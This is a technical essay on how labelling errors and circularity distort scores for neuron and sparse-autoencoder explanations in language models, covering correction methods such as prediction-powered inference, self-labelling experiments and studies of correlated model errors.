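Some scores barely change when labels are wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, took correct labels and either removed half of the positives at random or added as many false positives as there were correct ones. A useful score should fall in both cases, but only five of 18 did so reliably, including correlation and F1. Accuracy hardly changed when the category was rare. Variance reduction wasn't among the 18, but by the formula above, either change would roughly halve it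 for a rare category.

The choice of text also matters. Correlation failed the test with added labels when half of the examples were those that activated the neuron most strongly and the other half were random. Such a sample contains few of the wrongly labelled tokens that don't activate the neuron.

### Errors that follow the neuron's own pattern

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 tokens. Of these, 100 are named entities, all capitalized, and another 50 are capitalized for some other reason, such as starting a sentence. Neuron A has an activation of 1 on the entities and 0 elsewhere. Neuron B has an activation of 1 on all 150 capitalized tokens and 0 elsewhere. One labeller marks every capitalized token as an entity. Another marks all the entities and 50 other tokens at random. The table shows the variance reduction for the hypothesis "named entity".

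| Neuron | True labels | All capitalized tokens marked | 50 random tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fires on entities | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| B: fires on capitalized tokens | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Both labellers have 95% accuracy, 67% precision and perfect recall against the gold labels, so these measures can't distinguish them. But the first labeller reverses the order of the neurons, and a researcher using it would conclude that B is a perfect entity neuron. Its mistakes are an example of shared error, which is labelling error that follows the same pattern as the behaviour of the component being tested.

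We therefore can't rank labellers by overall accuracy. A labeller that misses 60 of the 100 entities at random and makes no other mistakes is only 94% accurate, but its labels still put A (0.38) ahead of B (0.24).

In the derivation, shared errors change the score by adding a term to the covariance of v and z. This term is the average covariance between v and z among tokens with the same true label. A researcher with some gold labels can check for it by comparing the neuron's mean activation on two groups of tokens outside the category, those the labeller marked and those it didn't. The means would be about equal if the errors were unrelated to the neuron, but for neuron B they are 1 and 0.

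Shared errors are a bigger problem when a researcher searches through many neurons. If the researcher tests every neuron in a model and keeps the one with the highest score, the search favours any neuron that happens to match the labeller's mistakes.

The same risk applies to parsers and taggers. An entity recogniser that relies too heavily on capital letters would produce the false result for neuron B whether it was trained on a corpus or prompted. The language model inside spaCy's English transformer pipeline may also have learned some of the same shortcuts as the target model. The risk is easiest to see when one model is both labeller and target, a case that researchers have tested directly.

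Social scientists have documented related errors in classifiers that label whole texts. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) studied a toxicity classifier on 448,000 news comments. The classifier was 92% accurate, but it wrongly marked comments as toxic more often when they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when the team used the classifier's labels, but they found no such relationship with human labels.

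TeBlunthuis and colleagues also point out that labelling errors can exaggerate a result, contrary to the common belief that errors only weaken it. Random errors do only weaken the result in a least-squares regression with two variables, the case derived above. In a regression with several explanatory variables, even random errors can push an estimate away from zero. A researcher who explains a neuron's activation with many labels at once therefore can't assume that errors make the test conservative.

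Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of such effects, *Large Language Model Hacking*. They used 18 language models to label text for 37 social science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and with human ones. Even labels from GPT-4o, the best model, led to a different conclusion from human labels about 31% of the time. On some tasks, the models' errors did more harm than random errors would have at the same F1, which suggests that the models' errors were related to the variables under test.

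F1 only weakly predicted which conclusions would be wrong. It accounted for 7.7% of the variance explained by the study's statistical model, which explained only 15% of the total. Whether a result reached statistical significance mattered much more, so the 31% doesn't carry over to neuron tests, where corpora are huge and effect size is what matters. But the estimated effect sizes were unreliable too, off by about 40% on average even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion. Current models are much stronger, but the study can't show how much smaller these errors would be with them.

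### Correcting a score with a random gold sample

A researcher can correct both kinds of error without knowing their pattern. The method is to label all N tokens by machine, have people label a random sample of n of them, and use the sample to estimate how far the machine labels are off. The variance reduction depends on four quantities. Two of them, the mean and variance of the activation, come from running the target model and involve no labels. The other two are the share of tokens in the category and the mean of activation times label:

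estimated mean of v·y = (average of v·z over all N tokens) + (average of v·(y − z) over the n gold tokens)

Leaving v out of this formula gives the estimate of β. The corrected score is then:

[mean(v·y) − mean(v) × β]² / [var(v) × β(1 − β)]

For neuron B and the labeller that marks every capitalized token, the machine labels give 0.15 for both the mean of v·z and the share of tokens in the category. In a random gold sample, about 5% of tokens are capitalized words that the labeller wrongly marked, so we subtract about 0.05 from each estimate, which leaves 0.10. The score then falls from 1.00 to its true value of 0.63.

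*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this approach to means, regression coefficients and other quantities. For a mean, it is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey research. The estimated mean is unbiased however bad the machine labels are, though a score calculated from two such means can still be slightly biased in small samples.

The gold sample must be separate from any text used to develop the labeller. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same text for both makes the labeller's errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. The same would happen if a researcher kept adjusting a prompt until its labels matched the gold sample.

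Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, adds two refinements. First, it fits a small statistical model that predicts the gold label from the machine label and other known features. It does this in rotation, so that no token's gold label contributes to its own prediction, g. Second, it allows some tokens a higher chance of selection than others. Each token then gets the value

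g + (R/π)(y − g)

where R is 1 if the token has a gold label and 0 otherwise, and π is its chance of selection. The researcher must know π, and it must be above zero for every token. If g is simply the machine label and every token has the same chance, averaging these values gives the earlier formula for β.

Egami and colleagues designed the method for regressions in which the label is the outcome, whereas a neuron test usually treats the label as the explanatory variable. With a single label this makes no difference, because the squared correlation is the same whichever variable is the outcome. One random gold sample can also correct the scores of every neuron tested against the same hypothesis, since the true labels don't depend on the neuron.

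### The price of correction for rare categories

Correcting the mean with a gold sample removes the bias from labelling errors but adds sampling noise. When N is very large, the variance of the corrected mean is about var(v·(y − z))/n, compared with var(v·y)/n for the gold sample alone. Machine labels therefore help only if their errors, weighted by v, vary less than v·y.

Machine labels may not make an estimate more precise when the category is rare. With the example labeller and a category covering 1% of tokens, the variance of y is 0.0099 and the variance of y − z is 0.020, so an estimate of β that uses corrected machine labels would have about twice the variance of one that ignores them. Correction works better for the mean of v·y, where it gives about a fifth of the variance of the gold-only estimate, because the neuron's activation is close to zero on most false positives.

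*PPI++* (2023) describes a version that multiplies the machine labels by a number λ, which the researcher estimates from the data. Setting λ to 0 ignores the machine labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. In the example, the best λ for estimating β is 0.31, which reduces the variance to 73% of the gold-only figure. This 27% reduction is again the squared correlation between true and assigned labels, so machine labels don't save much human work when they preserve little of a neuron's score.

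Estimating λ from a small sample adds noise, which can outweigh the benefit of using machine labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, machine labels help only if their correlation with the gold labels is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of gold labels. With 102 gold labels, the threshold is 0.1. For yes-or-no labels, the threshold also depends on how common the category is.

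If a category covers one token in 10,000, about nine in ten simple random samples of 1,000 tokens will contain no examples of it. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a stratified method that divides the data into groups of known size and draws gold labels from each. A researcher could apply this by sampling marked and unmarked tokens separately.

This is an efficient way to measure how many marked tokens are wrong, but it is still poor at finding the ones the labeller missed. Suppose the corpus has 100 million tokens, 10,000 of them in the category, and a very accurate labeller finds 9,000 of those and wrongly marks about 10,000 others. A gold sample of 1,000 marked tokens would contain about 470 real examples. But the 1,000 missed tokens are scattered among almost 100 million unmarked ones, so a sample of 1,000 unmarked tokens has only a 1% chance of including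 one. If it does, that token represents about 100,000 unmarked tokens, and the estimated number of misses is ten times the size of the whole category.

A better approach is to sample more heavily where a miss would affect the score. In their study of crowdworkers, Oikarinen and colleagues chose images using the neuron's activation and a cheap model's guess about the category, then weighted the images to correct for the uneven selection. This matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer images. With 90 images and two workers per image, testing one description cost $0.72, compared with about $600 for labelling the full dataset, and the expected error in the correlation was 12% to 16%. However, a sample chosen for one neuron is less useful for others.

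The noise depends mainly on the number of gold labels, not their share of the corpus, so advice to label a fixed share doesn't suit this work. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts label 5–10%, which would be at least 5 million tokens in a corpus of 100 million. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many gold labels a test needs.

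### How correction performs on language-model labels

Egami and colleagues tested their correction method on 18 datasets. In one, a language model identified misinformation with 78% accuracy, and uncorrected estimates of how common misinformation was had a typical error of 9.2 percentage points. Using 100 gold labels alone gave an error of 5.0 points, and combining them with the model's labels reduced it to 4.3. Correction raised the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value from less than 1% to 96%.

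Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two methods on four datasets, with labels from three language models and BERT. On average, both methods did better than gold labels alone. Design-based supervised learning was usually the better of the two, but on one dataset it did worse than gold labels alone, for reasons the team couldn't identify. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 gold labels. In the misinformation test, 100 were enough for Egami and colleagues, but they were estimating a single proportion, while this benchmark estimated five regression coefficients at once.

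In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. The table gives the typical error of the regression coefficients, in percentage points, when each text gets a single label. The ranges cover the three models.

| | Hate speech (300 gold labels) | Protest events (450 gold labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Machine labels, uncorrected | 3.3–5.5 | 3.4–4.0 |
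| Prediction-powered inference | 5.7–6.3 | 5.2–5.4 |
| Design-based supervised learning | 4.8–4.9 | 4.3–4.4 |

Plain prediction-powered inference did no better than gold labels alone on either dataset, while design-based supervised learning did better with every model. But on protest events, the uncorrected labels had the lowest error, because their bias was smaller than the noise that correction added. Researchers can't count on this, since they need gold labels to measure the bias.

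Wang and Li also had each model give a probability for every category. Using these probabilities instead of single labels reduced the error remaining after correction in all their main comparisons, by 3% to 21% with prediction-powered inference and by 1% to 4% with design-based supervised learning. A hypothesis label could also be a number between 0 and 1, to show uncertainty about a word such as "runs".

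The added noise also makes real effects harder to detect. When Baumann and colleagues applied design-based supervised learning and a similar method, false discoveries fell to the expected rate, but the share of real effects missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. In a neuron test, a score corrected with a small gold sample may therefore have a confidence interval too wide to separate two competing hypotheses.

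Correction also assumes the gold labels are correct. If the annotators mark capitalized words as entities too, y − z is zero on those words, and neuron B keeps its score of 1.00.

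## Experiments on models that label what they themselves compute

A labeller that marks every capitalized word as an entity gives a perfect entity score to a neuron that fires on capitals. Such a match could arise by accident, but it seems more likely if the labels come from the target model or from a model with similar training. People call this problem circularity, and the word covers three arrangements:

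- **Self-labelling:** the target model labels the text on which its own neurons are tested.
- **Labelling by a relative:** the labels come from a model of the same family, or one trained on similar data.
- **A closed loop:** one model proposes the category, labels the text and judges the result. It may have nothing in common with the target model.

| Arrangement | Possible distortion | What a damaging result would look like |
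|---|---|---|
| Self-labelling | The neuron under test helps to cause the labelling mistakes | The neuron is more active on wrongly marked tokens than on others outside the category, and switching it off removes the mistakes |
| Labelling by a relative | Both models learned the same shortcut | The neuron's activations match the relative's mistakes more closely than those of an equally accurate, unrelated model |
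| Closed loop | The model misunderstands the category, and no later step exposes this | Invented categories pass the test about as often as real ones |

In the self-labelling test, the damaging result is that labelling mistakes disappear when the neuron is switched off. A change in the labels alone isn't enough, because a neuron that really represents plural nouns may help the model label them correctly, and switching it off could then add mistakes.

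Self-labelling is also a somewhat indirect measure of what the model computes. In the neuron test, the target model processes only the text. To produce labels, it also processes instructions and answers after the whole passage, so the same neuron may have a different activation on the same word. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how closely the labels follow the model's internal states.

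When a model labels the text used to study its own neurons, the one safeguard is comparing the labels with the neurons' activations. If labels produced without access to a neuron's activations still predict them on new text, they must track something the neuron responds to, even if the category has the wrong name. Replacing this comparison with the labelling model's own judgement removes the safeguard.

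### Prompted answers and probabilities from the same model

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of measuring what a model has learned about language. One method reads the model's probabilities directly, for example to check whether "are" is more probable than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The other puts the text in a prompt and asks the model which word is most likely to come next. If the prompted answers accurately reflected these probabilities, the two methods would always agree.

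The experiments used three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The four tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two last words, judging whether a single sentence was good English, and choosing the better of two sentences. Each task had three prompts, none with worked examples. The direct method nearly always did at least as well as the prompts. The two methods' scores were highly correlated for some prompts, but the correlation weakened as the task or prompt became less like next-word prediction, and labelling plural nouns is less like it than any of these tasks.

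Those models are small by current standards. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, extended the comparison to 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Their first experiment used 1,048 pairs of similar sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they calculated two scores:

direct score = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

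prompted score = log P(answer favouring sentence 1) − log P(answer favouring sentence 2)

For prompts that showed both sentences, they averaged the score over the two orders, because models may favour whichever option comes first. Every model beat chance with both methods. Models with at least 70 billion parameters did better when prompted, and smaller ones did better with the direct method, so Hu and Levy's ranking of the methods doesn't hold for large models.

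Agreement between prompted answers and model probabilities was low, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. If each method were right on 90% of pairs, this kappa would mean that about a third of one method's mistakes were also made by the other, compared with a tenth if the mistakes were unrelated.

Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's prompted answers match its own probabilities better than they match another model's, which would be evidence of introspection. They used the 294 pairs on which the results varied enough to be informative, and correlated each model's prompted scores with the direct scores of every model, including itself. No correlation exceeded 0.25. Correlations were higher between similar models, but comparing a model with itself gave no further increase. Copies trained from different random seeds predicted each other about as well as they predicted themselves. A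 second experiment, on word prediction, gave the same result, even with nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

Using a sibling of the target model to label the text, instead of the target itself, therefore probably offers little protection against circularity. An unrelated model may not offer much more, since the correlation for unrelated pairs was only 0.03 lower than for a model paired with itself. However, these experiments measured the probabilities of words and sentences, which depend on the whole network, so a single neuron could still be closely tied to the labels.

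### Models trained to explain themselves

Experiments with fine-tuned models seem to show the opposite. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models fine-tuned on the same facts. But for some properties of long responses, the self-predicting models did no better than guessing the most common behaviour, and they had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway their answers. Song and colleagues object that the study did not control for how similar the models were.

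Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the idea to internal states. They fine-tuned "explainer" models on three tasks:

- describing what activates a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent in the target model
- predicting what the target model will output if some of its activations are replaced with those from another input
- predicting how its answer to a multiple-choice question will change if a hint is removed.

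The table gives the percentage of fully correct predictions on the last two tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the target model.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues, mainly because they tested models that had no training in self-explanation, which is also how researchers normally use a labeller. Without that training, Qwen3-8B could hardly do either task. The first two tasks also inserted the activation vector itself among the word vectors of the explainer's prompt, and a labeller never gets that vector. Access to the vector can't be the whole explanation, because the hint task used only text and had the largest gap between the two trained models.

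Similarity explains part of the advantage too. On the latents of Llama 3.1 8B, that model's own descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100, those of its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0, and those of Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The predecessor did as well as the target model, as Song and colleagues' results would predict. In the other two tasks, none of the explainers was closely related to the target, so those results can't show whether the advantage comes from self-knowledge or similarity.

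Training a model to explain itself poses a risk for labelling, because it could create a link between labels and internal states that is weak in ordinary models. Researchers who fine-tune a target model this way should get the labels for testing its explanations from a source other than that model.

The study also shows how a closed loop can go wrong. Language models had written the reference descriptions of the latents, and GPT-4.1-mini judged how well the explainers' descriptions matched them. Li and colleagues read 100 descriptions that had scored zero and found that only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer, while 43.5% were due to poor reference descriptions. For example, one latent responded to phrases such as "rather than", but its reference described technical computing terms, so the explainer scored zero for correctly describing comparisons and contrasts.

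### Sorting sentences by invented constructions

Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, tested what happens when the category doesn't exist. A construction is a pattern that pairs a form with a meaning, such as the double object in "I faxed you the contract". Dunn and Eida took 500 sentences from English UD treebanks, 100 for each of five clause types, and checked that each set contained only one construction. They invented five names, including "Reverted Focus" and "Pristine Exemplar", for constructions that don't exist.

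Each prompt contained an invented name for a construction, an example sentence and six more sentences of the same clause type, and GPT-4 had to pick the three that were instances of the construction. There were 100 prompts for each combination of name and clause type, or 2,500 in total. No choice of three could be correct, but GPT-4 replied only a handful of times that nothing matched.

To simulate a hypothesis test, Dunn and Eida treated consistency as accuracy. A pair of sentences that GPT-4 always sorted the same way scored 100%, and a pair that it grouped together twice and separated once scored 66%. The averages ranged from 90.3% to 94.5%, and the choice of name made little difference. Dunn and Eida conclude that a linguist who had proposed these constructions would have found them "overwhelmingly confirmed". But when they compared sentences from the two groups by hand, they found no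 grammatical difference. For example, both groups of passives contained sentences with "driven by".

The consistency scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Each prompt's six sentences form 15 pairs, while all 100 sentences form 4,950, so over 100 prompts each pair appears only 0.3 times on average. Most pairs that appear do so only once, and a pair seen once can't be sorted inconsistently. If such pairs count as 100% consistent, random sorting would score about 94% to 97%, depending on how the average weights the pairs. Dunn and Eida don't give a chance level.

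They also pooled the replies and divided each set of sentences into two clusters. Between 71% and 81% of sentences appeared only alongside others from their own cluster, which suggests that GPT-4 did have some stable preferences. But this measure has no chance level to compare it with either, and they fitted the clusters to the same replies they used to calculate it.

Their second experiment used Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, and no prompts. They averaged each sentence's internal vectors, used a clustering algorithm to split each set of 100 sentences into two groups, and trained a classifier to tell the groups apart. Its F1 was between 0.93 and 0.99, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 for telling real constructions apart. One set of passives formed a single group, so there was nothing to classify. This result was also likely from the start, because the clustering algorithm always leaves a flat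 boundary between two groups and the classifier separates groups with a flat boundary. The classifier should therefore do well whatever the groups have in common.

The experiments therefore don't establish that either model has learned false constructions. They support Dunn and Eida's warning about confirmation bias, because both tests gave high scores to categories with no linguistic basis. GPT-4 also had little opportunity to object, since the prompt told it to output three sentences. A labelling prompt should explicitly allow "none" as a correct answer.

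A neuron test is harder to pass by accident, because the labels have to predict activations that the labeller has never seen. Dunn and Eida didn't compare GPT-4's groups with Pythia's activations. If labels for "Reverted Focus" predicted a neuron's activations on new text about as well as labels for real constructions do, that would be damaging for interpretability.

### Parsers and taggers built on language models

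Defenders of prompted labelling can reply that parsers and taggers aren't fully independent of language models either. The documentation for the two most common toolkits, spaCy and Stanza, largely supports this. The table draws on spaCy's *Trained Models & Pipelines* and Stanza's release notes, *Multiple default models and a combined EN NER model*.

| Pipeline | Pretrained language model behind the tagger and parser |
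|---|---|
| spaCy small, medium and large | None, though the medium and large versions include word vectors |
| spaCy transformer (English) | RoBERTa |
| Stanza default-fast | None |
| Stanza default | A character-level language model |
| Stanza default-accurate | A transformer, if one is available for the language |

In spaCy's transformer pipelines, the tagger, parser and entity recogniser all take their input from the same transformer, so a mistake in how it represents a word could affect all three. Stanza has come to depend more on pretrained models. According to its release notes, v1.11.0 added the option of using the pretrained character-level model even to divide text into words. For English, Stanza offers parsers built on ELECTRA, a pretrained transformer, as well as versions without the character-level model.

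Pretraining can make different parsers more alike. *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing* (Kulmizev, de Lhoneux et al., 2019) compared two parser designs in 13 languages. A transition-based parser builds the tree in a series of small decisions, while a graph-based parser scores the possible links between words and then finds the best complete tree. Early versions were about equally accurate overall, but the transition-based parser was better on short sentences and the graph-based one on long sentences. When both used word vectors from a pretrained model, ELMo or BERT, they became almost equivalent in accuracy and in the kinds of error they made.

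This doesn't necessarily mean that the parsers inherited mistakes from BERT. Kulmizev and colleagues attribute it to the vectors giving the transition-based parser information about the whole sentence, which it had previously lacked when making early decisions. And two parsers can have trouble with the same kinds of sentence without getting the same words wrong.

The reply is only partly right. A parser built on RoBERTa may share some shortcuts with a target model, but training on a treebank penalises any shortcut that conflicts with the human annotation. A prompted model gets no such correction for the category in question. For categories that parsers cover, researchers can also choose a pipeline without a pretrained language model. It will usually be less accurate, but comparing the two can show whether a neuron's score depends on labelling with a pretrained model.

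### Mistakes that model families share

Using a labeller from another company helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the model being studied. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
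|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

In the Hugging Face collection, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing a base architecture added another 7.6. In HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues estimate that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they would choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rising to 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

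A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Researchers therefore can't reliably tell from models' names whether they are independent.

The study also had models judge other models, with each judge's own answers as the reference. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. The judging step of a closed loop carries the same risk.

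*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides more recent evidence from a task closer to labelling. It compares language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of automatic judge, at grading against written criteria. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high reasoning effort. Shared training is one possible cause. Another is that the criteria left some conventions unstated, so every judge read them too literally.

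Models can share many mistakes and still disagree often. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports widespread disagreement even among frontier models, and argues that choosing a model to annotate data means choosing that model's pattern of errors.

None of these figures transfers directly to hypothesis labels. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so what matters is whether two labellers go wrong on the same tokens. The example labeller from the previous section had a precision of 31% on a category covering 1% of tokens. If a researcher uses two such labellers and keeps only the tokens that both mark, precision rises to 95% when their mistakes are independent, but only to 45% when half of their false positives coincide. (Both figures assume that their misses are independent.)

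### Checks for circular labelling

The simplest check is to label the same text with two models from different families and calculate the neuron's score with each set of labels. If the category is grammatical, a parser without a pretrained language model can provide a third set. A large change in the score shows that at least one set is misleading, and the tokens to read are those where the labels differ. A stable score is weaker evidence that the labels are sound, because the labellers may share a mistake that affects the score.

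A gold sample, labelled by people, can reveal mistakes that all the models share. Some of the sample should come from tokens that every model marks, since comparing the models' labels can't reveal errors there. The annotators should work from the written definition, without seeing the models' labels. The sample also allows the previous section's check for shared errors, which measures the gap in mean activation between wrongly marked and correctly unmarked tokens. If the gap is much larger with labels from the target model or a relative than with labels from an unrelated model of similar accuracy, that would count against using the target model or its relative as the labeller.

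**Invented control categories.** Researchers can adapt Dunn and Eida's idea to neuron tests by giving the labeller plausible names and definitions for several categories that don't exist. The prompt should allow the labeller to mark nothing. If it still marks tokens, the researcher runs the same search over neurons as for the real hypothesis and records the best score for each invented category. The real hypothesis should score clearly higher than these. For a fair comparison, the invented categories should cover a similar share of tokens to the real one.

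An invented category can score well if the labeller applies its meaningless name to a real pattern. For example, a labeller given the name "Reverted Focus" might mark phrases moved to the front of a sentence, and some neuron might respond to exactly those phrases. Someone reading the marked tokens would discover this.

Tests with invented names won't reveal every shortcut, so testing the obvious rival explanations can help too. For example, a supposed entity neuron may actually respond to capitalization, and code can label every capitalized token without error. If those labels explain the activations as well as the entity labels do, the researcher needs gold labels for capitalized words that aren't entities and for entities written in lower case to distinguish the two explanations.

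## Interpretability studies compared by the source of their labels

Published interpretability studies have taken their labels from gold annotations, parsers, prompted models, and small models trained on a prompted model's output. Depending on the study, a labelling mistake can change a measured score, change what a model learns in training, or give the result a misleading name without changing any numbers.

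### Parts of speech with gold labels

Bondielli and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents correspond to parts of speech. They ran Llama 3 8B on GUM, an English treebank of 252,284 tokens from many genres, with one of 17 gold tags on every token. They used an SAE to convert activations near the model's last layer into 131,072 latents.

For each part of speech, the study trained a linear probe to separate its tokens from all others and ranked the latents by their weight in the probe. It then took latents from the top of the ranking until 95% of the category's tokens activated at least one of them. Coordinating conjunctions needed four latents, nouns 34 and adjectives about 80. Together the groups contained 498 different latents. A classifier that used only these latents tagged 89% of words correctly, about as many as one that used every latent.

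Words in one category also activated latents from other categories' groups. In the study, an average noun activated latents from about three of the 17 groups, and an average interjection from about ten. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that the SAE represents a part of speech with a group of partly shared latents rather than with one latent per category.

They also tested whether the probes had simply memorised which words are nouns. As a control, they gave each distinct word a random tag and trained the probe again. The table compares this control with the original probe and probes that used other inputs.

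| Input to the probe | Tags | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | gold | 88% | 0.78 |
| SAE latents | random for each word | 54% | 0.42 |
| Llama's word vectors, before the first layer | gold | 88% | 0.78 |
| Llama's activations, without the SAE | gold | 92% | 0.84 |

The third row suggests that word identity plays more than the minor role they infer from the gap between the first two rows. A probe on Llama's word vectors, which contain no information about context, did as well as one on the SAE latents. Most English words usually have one tag, so a probe can get most of them right from the word alone.

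A different labeller would therefore probably not change the overall accuracy much, since labellers rarely disagree about words like "the" or "Paris". It could change the group sizes more. If 10% of the tokens labelled as adjectives were mislabelled, a group that was active on every true adjective would cover only 90% of the labelled ones. To reach 95%, it would also have to be active on half of the mislabelled tokens, which might take more latents and make adjectives look more spread out than they are.

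Labelling errors affect the rarest tags most. The training text has 177,410 tokens, of which only 331 have the tag X, for words that fit no other category. A labeller that wrongly gave this tag to 0.2% of the other tokens would more than double the category's size. Tagging conventions also matter. GUM counts "like", "well" and "God" as interjections in some contexts, and Bondielli and colleagues suggest this is one reason interjections overlap with so many other groups.

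A poor match between latents and labels can also come from the SAE itself. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. In their simplest example, the SAE has a single latent for two features, and the second feature occurs only alongside the first, in 20% of cases. The latent mostly tracks the first feature but also picks up the second, about a quarter as strongly.

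To measure this effect in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old latents had shifted in the directions of the new ones. This measurement needs no labels. The effect was strongest in small SAEs, but even the largest they tested, with 65,536 latents, showed some of it. An SAE therefore might not get a perfect score even with perfect labels, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean the labels are wrong.

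### A parser that decides what a model learns from

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to determine the training data. It tests influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output. To check whether these estimates pick out the right examples, the researchers needed to know which training sentences contained a particular grammatical pattern.

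One study trained a parser on GUM, ran it over a large collection of openly licensed text, and wrote a filter for each of four patterns. These included "there" followed by a quantifier, as in "There are few cars", and negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. The study then trained one language model on all the text and another on the text without the matching sentences. If the second model failed to prefer correct sentences to incorrect ones, it must have needed the removed sentences.

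This retraining step also checks the labels. With 5.6 billion tokens of training text, removing the matching sentences lowered accuracy on negative polarity items from 86% to 54%. Guessing would give 50%, so the parser and filter must have caught most of the useful examples.

For sentences with "there", the second model stayed above chance. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the filter missed some examples and that the pattern is easy to learn anyway. The model may also have generalised from related sentences, an explanation proposed in earlier work on removing constructions from training text. The result would look the same whether it came from this generalisation or from a mistake by the labeller.

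A second labeller could help separate these explanations. The researchers could draw a few thousand sentences containing "there" from the filtered text and have people or a prompted model look for missed examples. Labelling all the text with a prompted model would be much harder. The team has released 10 billion parsed tokens. At the 25 to 50 tokens per word estimated earlier for labelling whole passages, a prompted model would have to process 250 to 500 billion tokens to label them all.

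Missed examples would also affect the main result. For each test sentence, the team checked how many of the ten training sentences ranked as most influential contained the pattern. The share was as high as 86% for "there" but at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". These figures may be too low, because a sentence that contains the pattern counts as a wrong answer if the filter missed it. The team also found that most of the sentences without the full pattern were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

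### ChatGPT as a namer of word clusters

Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, made an early case for model-written labels. They argued that annotated corpora restrict researchers to general linguistic categories, and that human annotators are too slow to cover everything a model represents. In an earlier project, people annotated only 279 groups of words from one layer of BERT, whereas Mousi and colleagues used ChatGPT to label 39,000 groups from several models.

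One study started from the models' own activations. It took about 25,000 distinct words from news text, with ten occurrences of each, and recorded the vector that each model computed for every occurrence. A clustering algorithm then merged similar vectors until 600 clusters remained in each layer. The study gave ChatGPT the list of words in each cluster, without the sentences they came from, and asked for a short label. It then applied that label to every word in the cluster.

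Three raters judged the labels of 269 BERT clusters that already had human labels. They saw each cluster as a word cloud with some example sentences. By majority vote, they found 244 of the labels (90.7%) acceptable and 181 (67% of all 269) both acceptable and accurate. Their agreement on accuracy was low (a kappa of 0.34).

They considered ChatGPT's labels better than the human ones for 82 clusters, equally good for 121 and worse for 58. The study reports that 75.5% of ChatGPT's labels were at least as good as the human ones. The comparison may have favoured ChatGPT because the human labels were codes that ran from general to specific, ending in a term such as "ice hockey", while ChatGPT wrote ordinary phrases such as "terms related to ice hockey".

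### Grammar that ChatGPT missed

The two sets of labels also describe different kinds of relationship between the words in a cluster.

| Type of label | Human annotators | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 68.4% | 85.5% |
| Form of the word, such as a hyphen or capital letter | 16.7% | 1.1% |
| Morphology | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Syntax | 2.2% | none |
| Uninterpretable | 9.7% | 3.3% |

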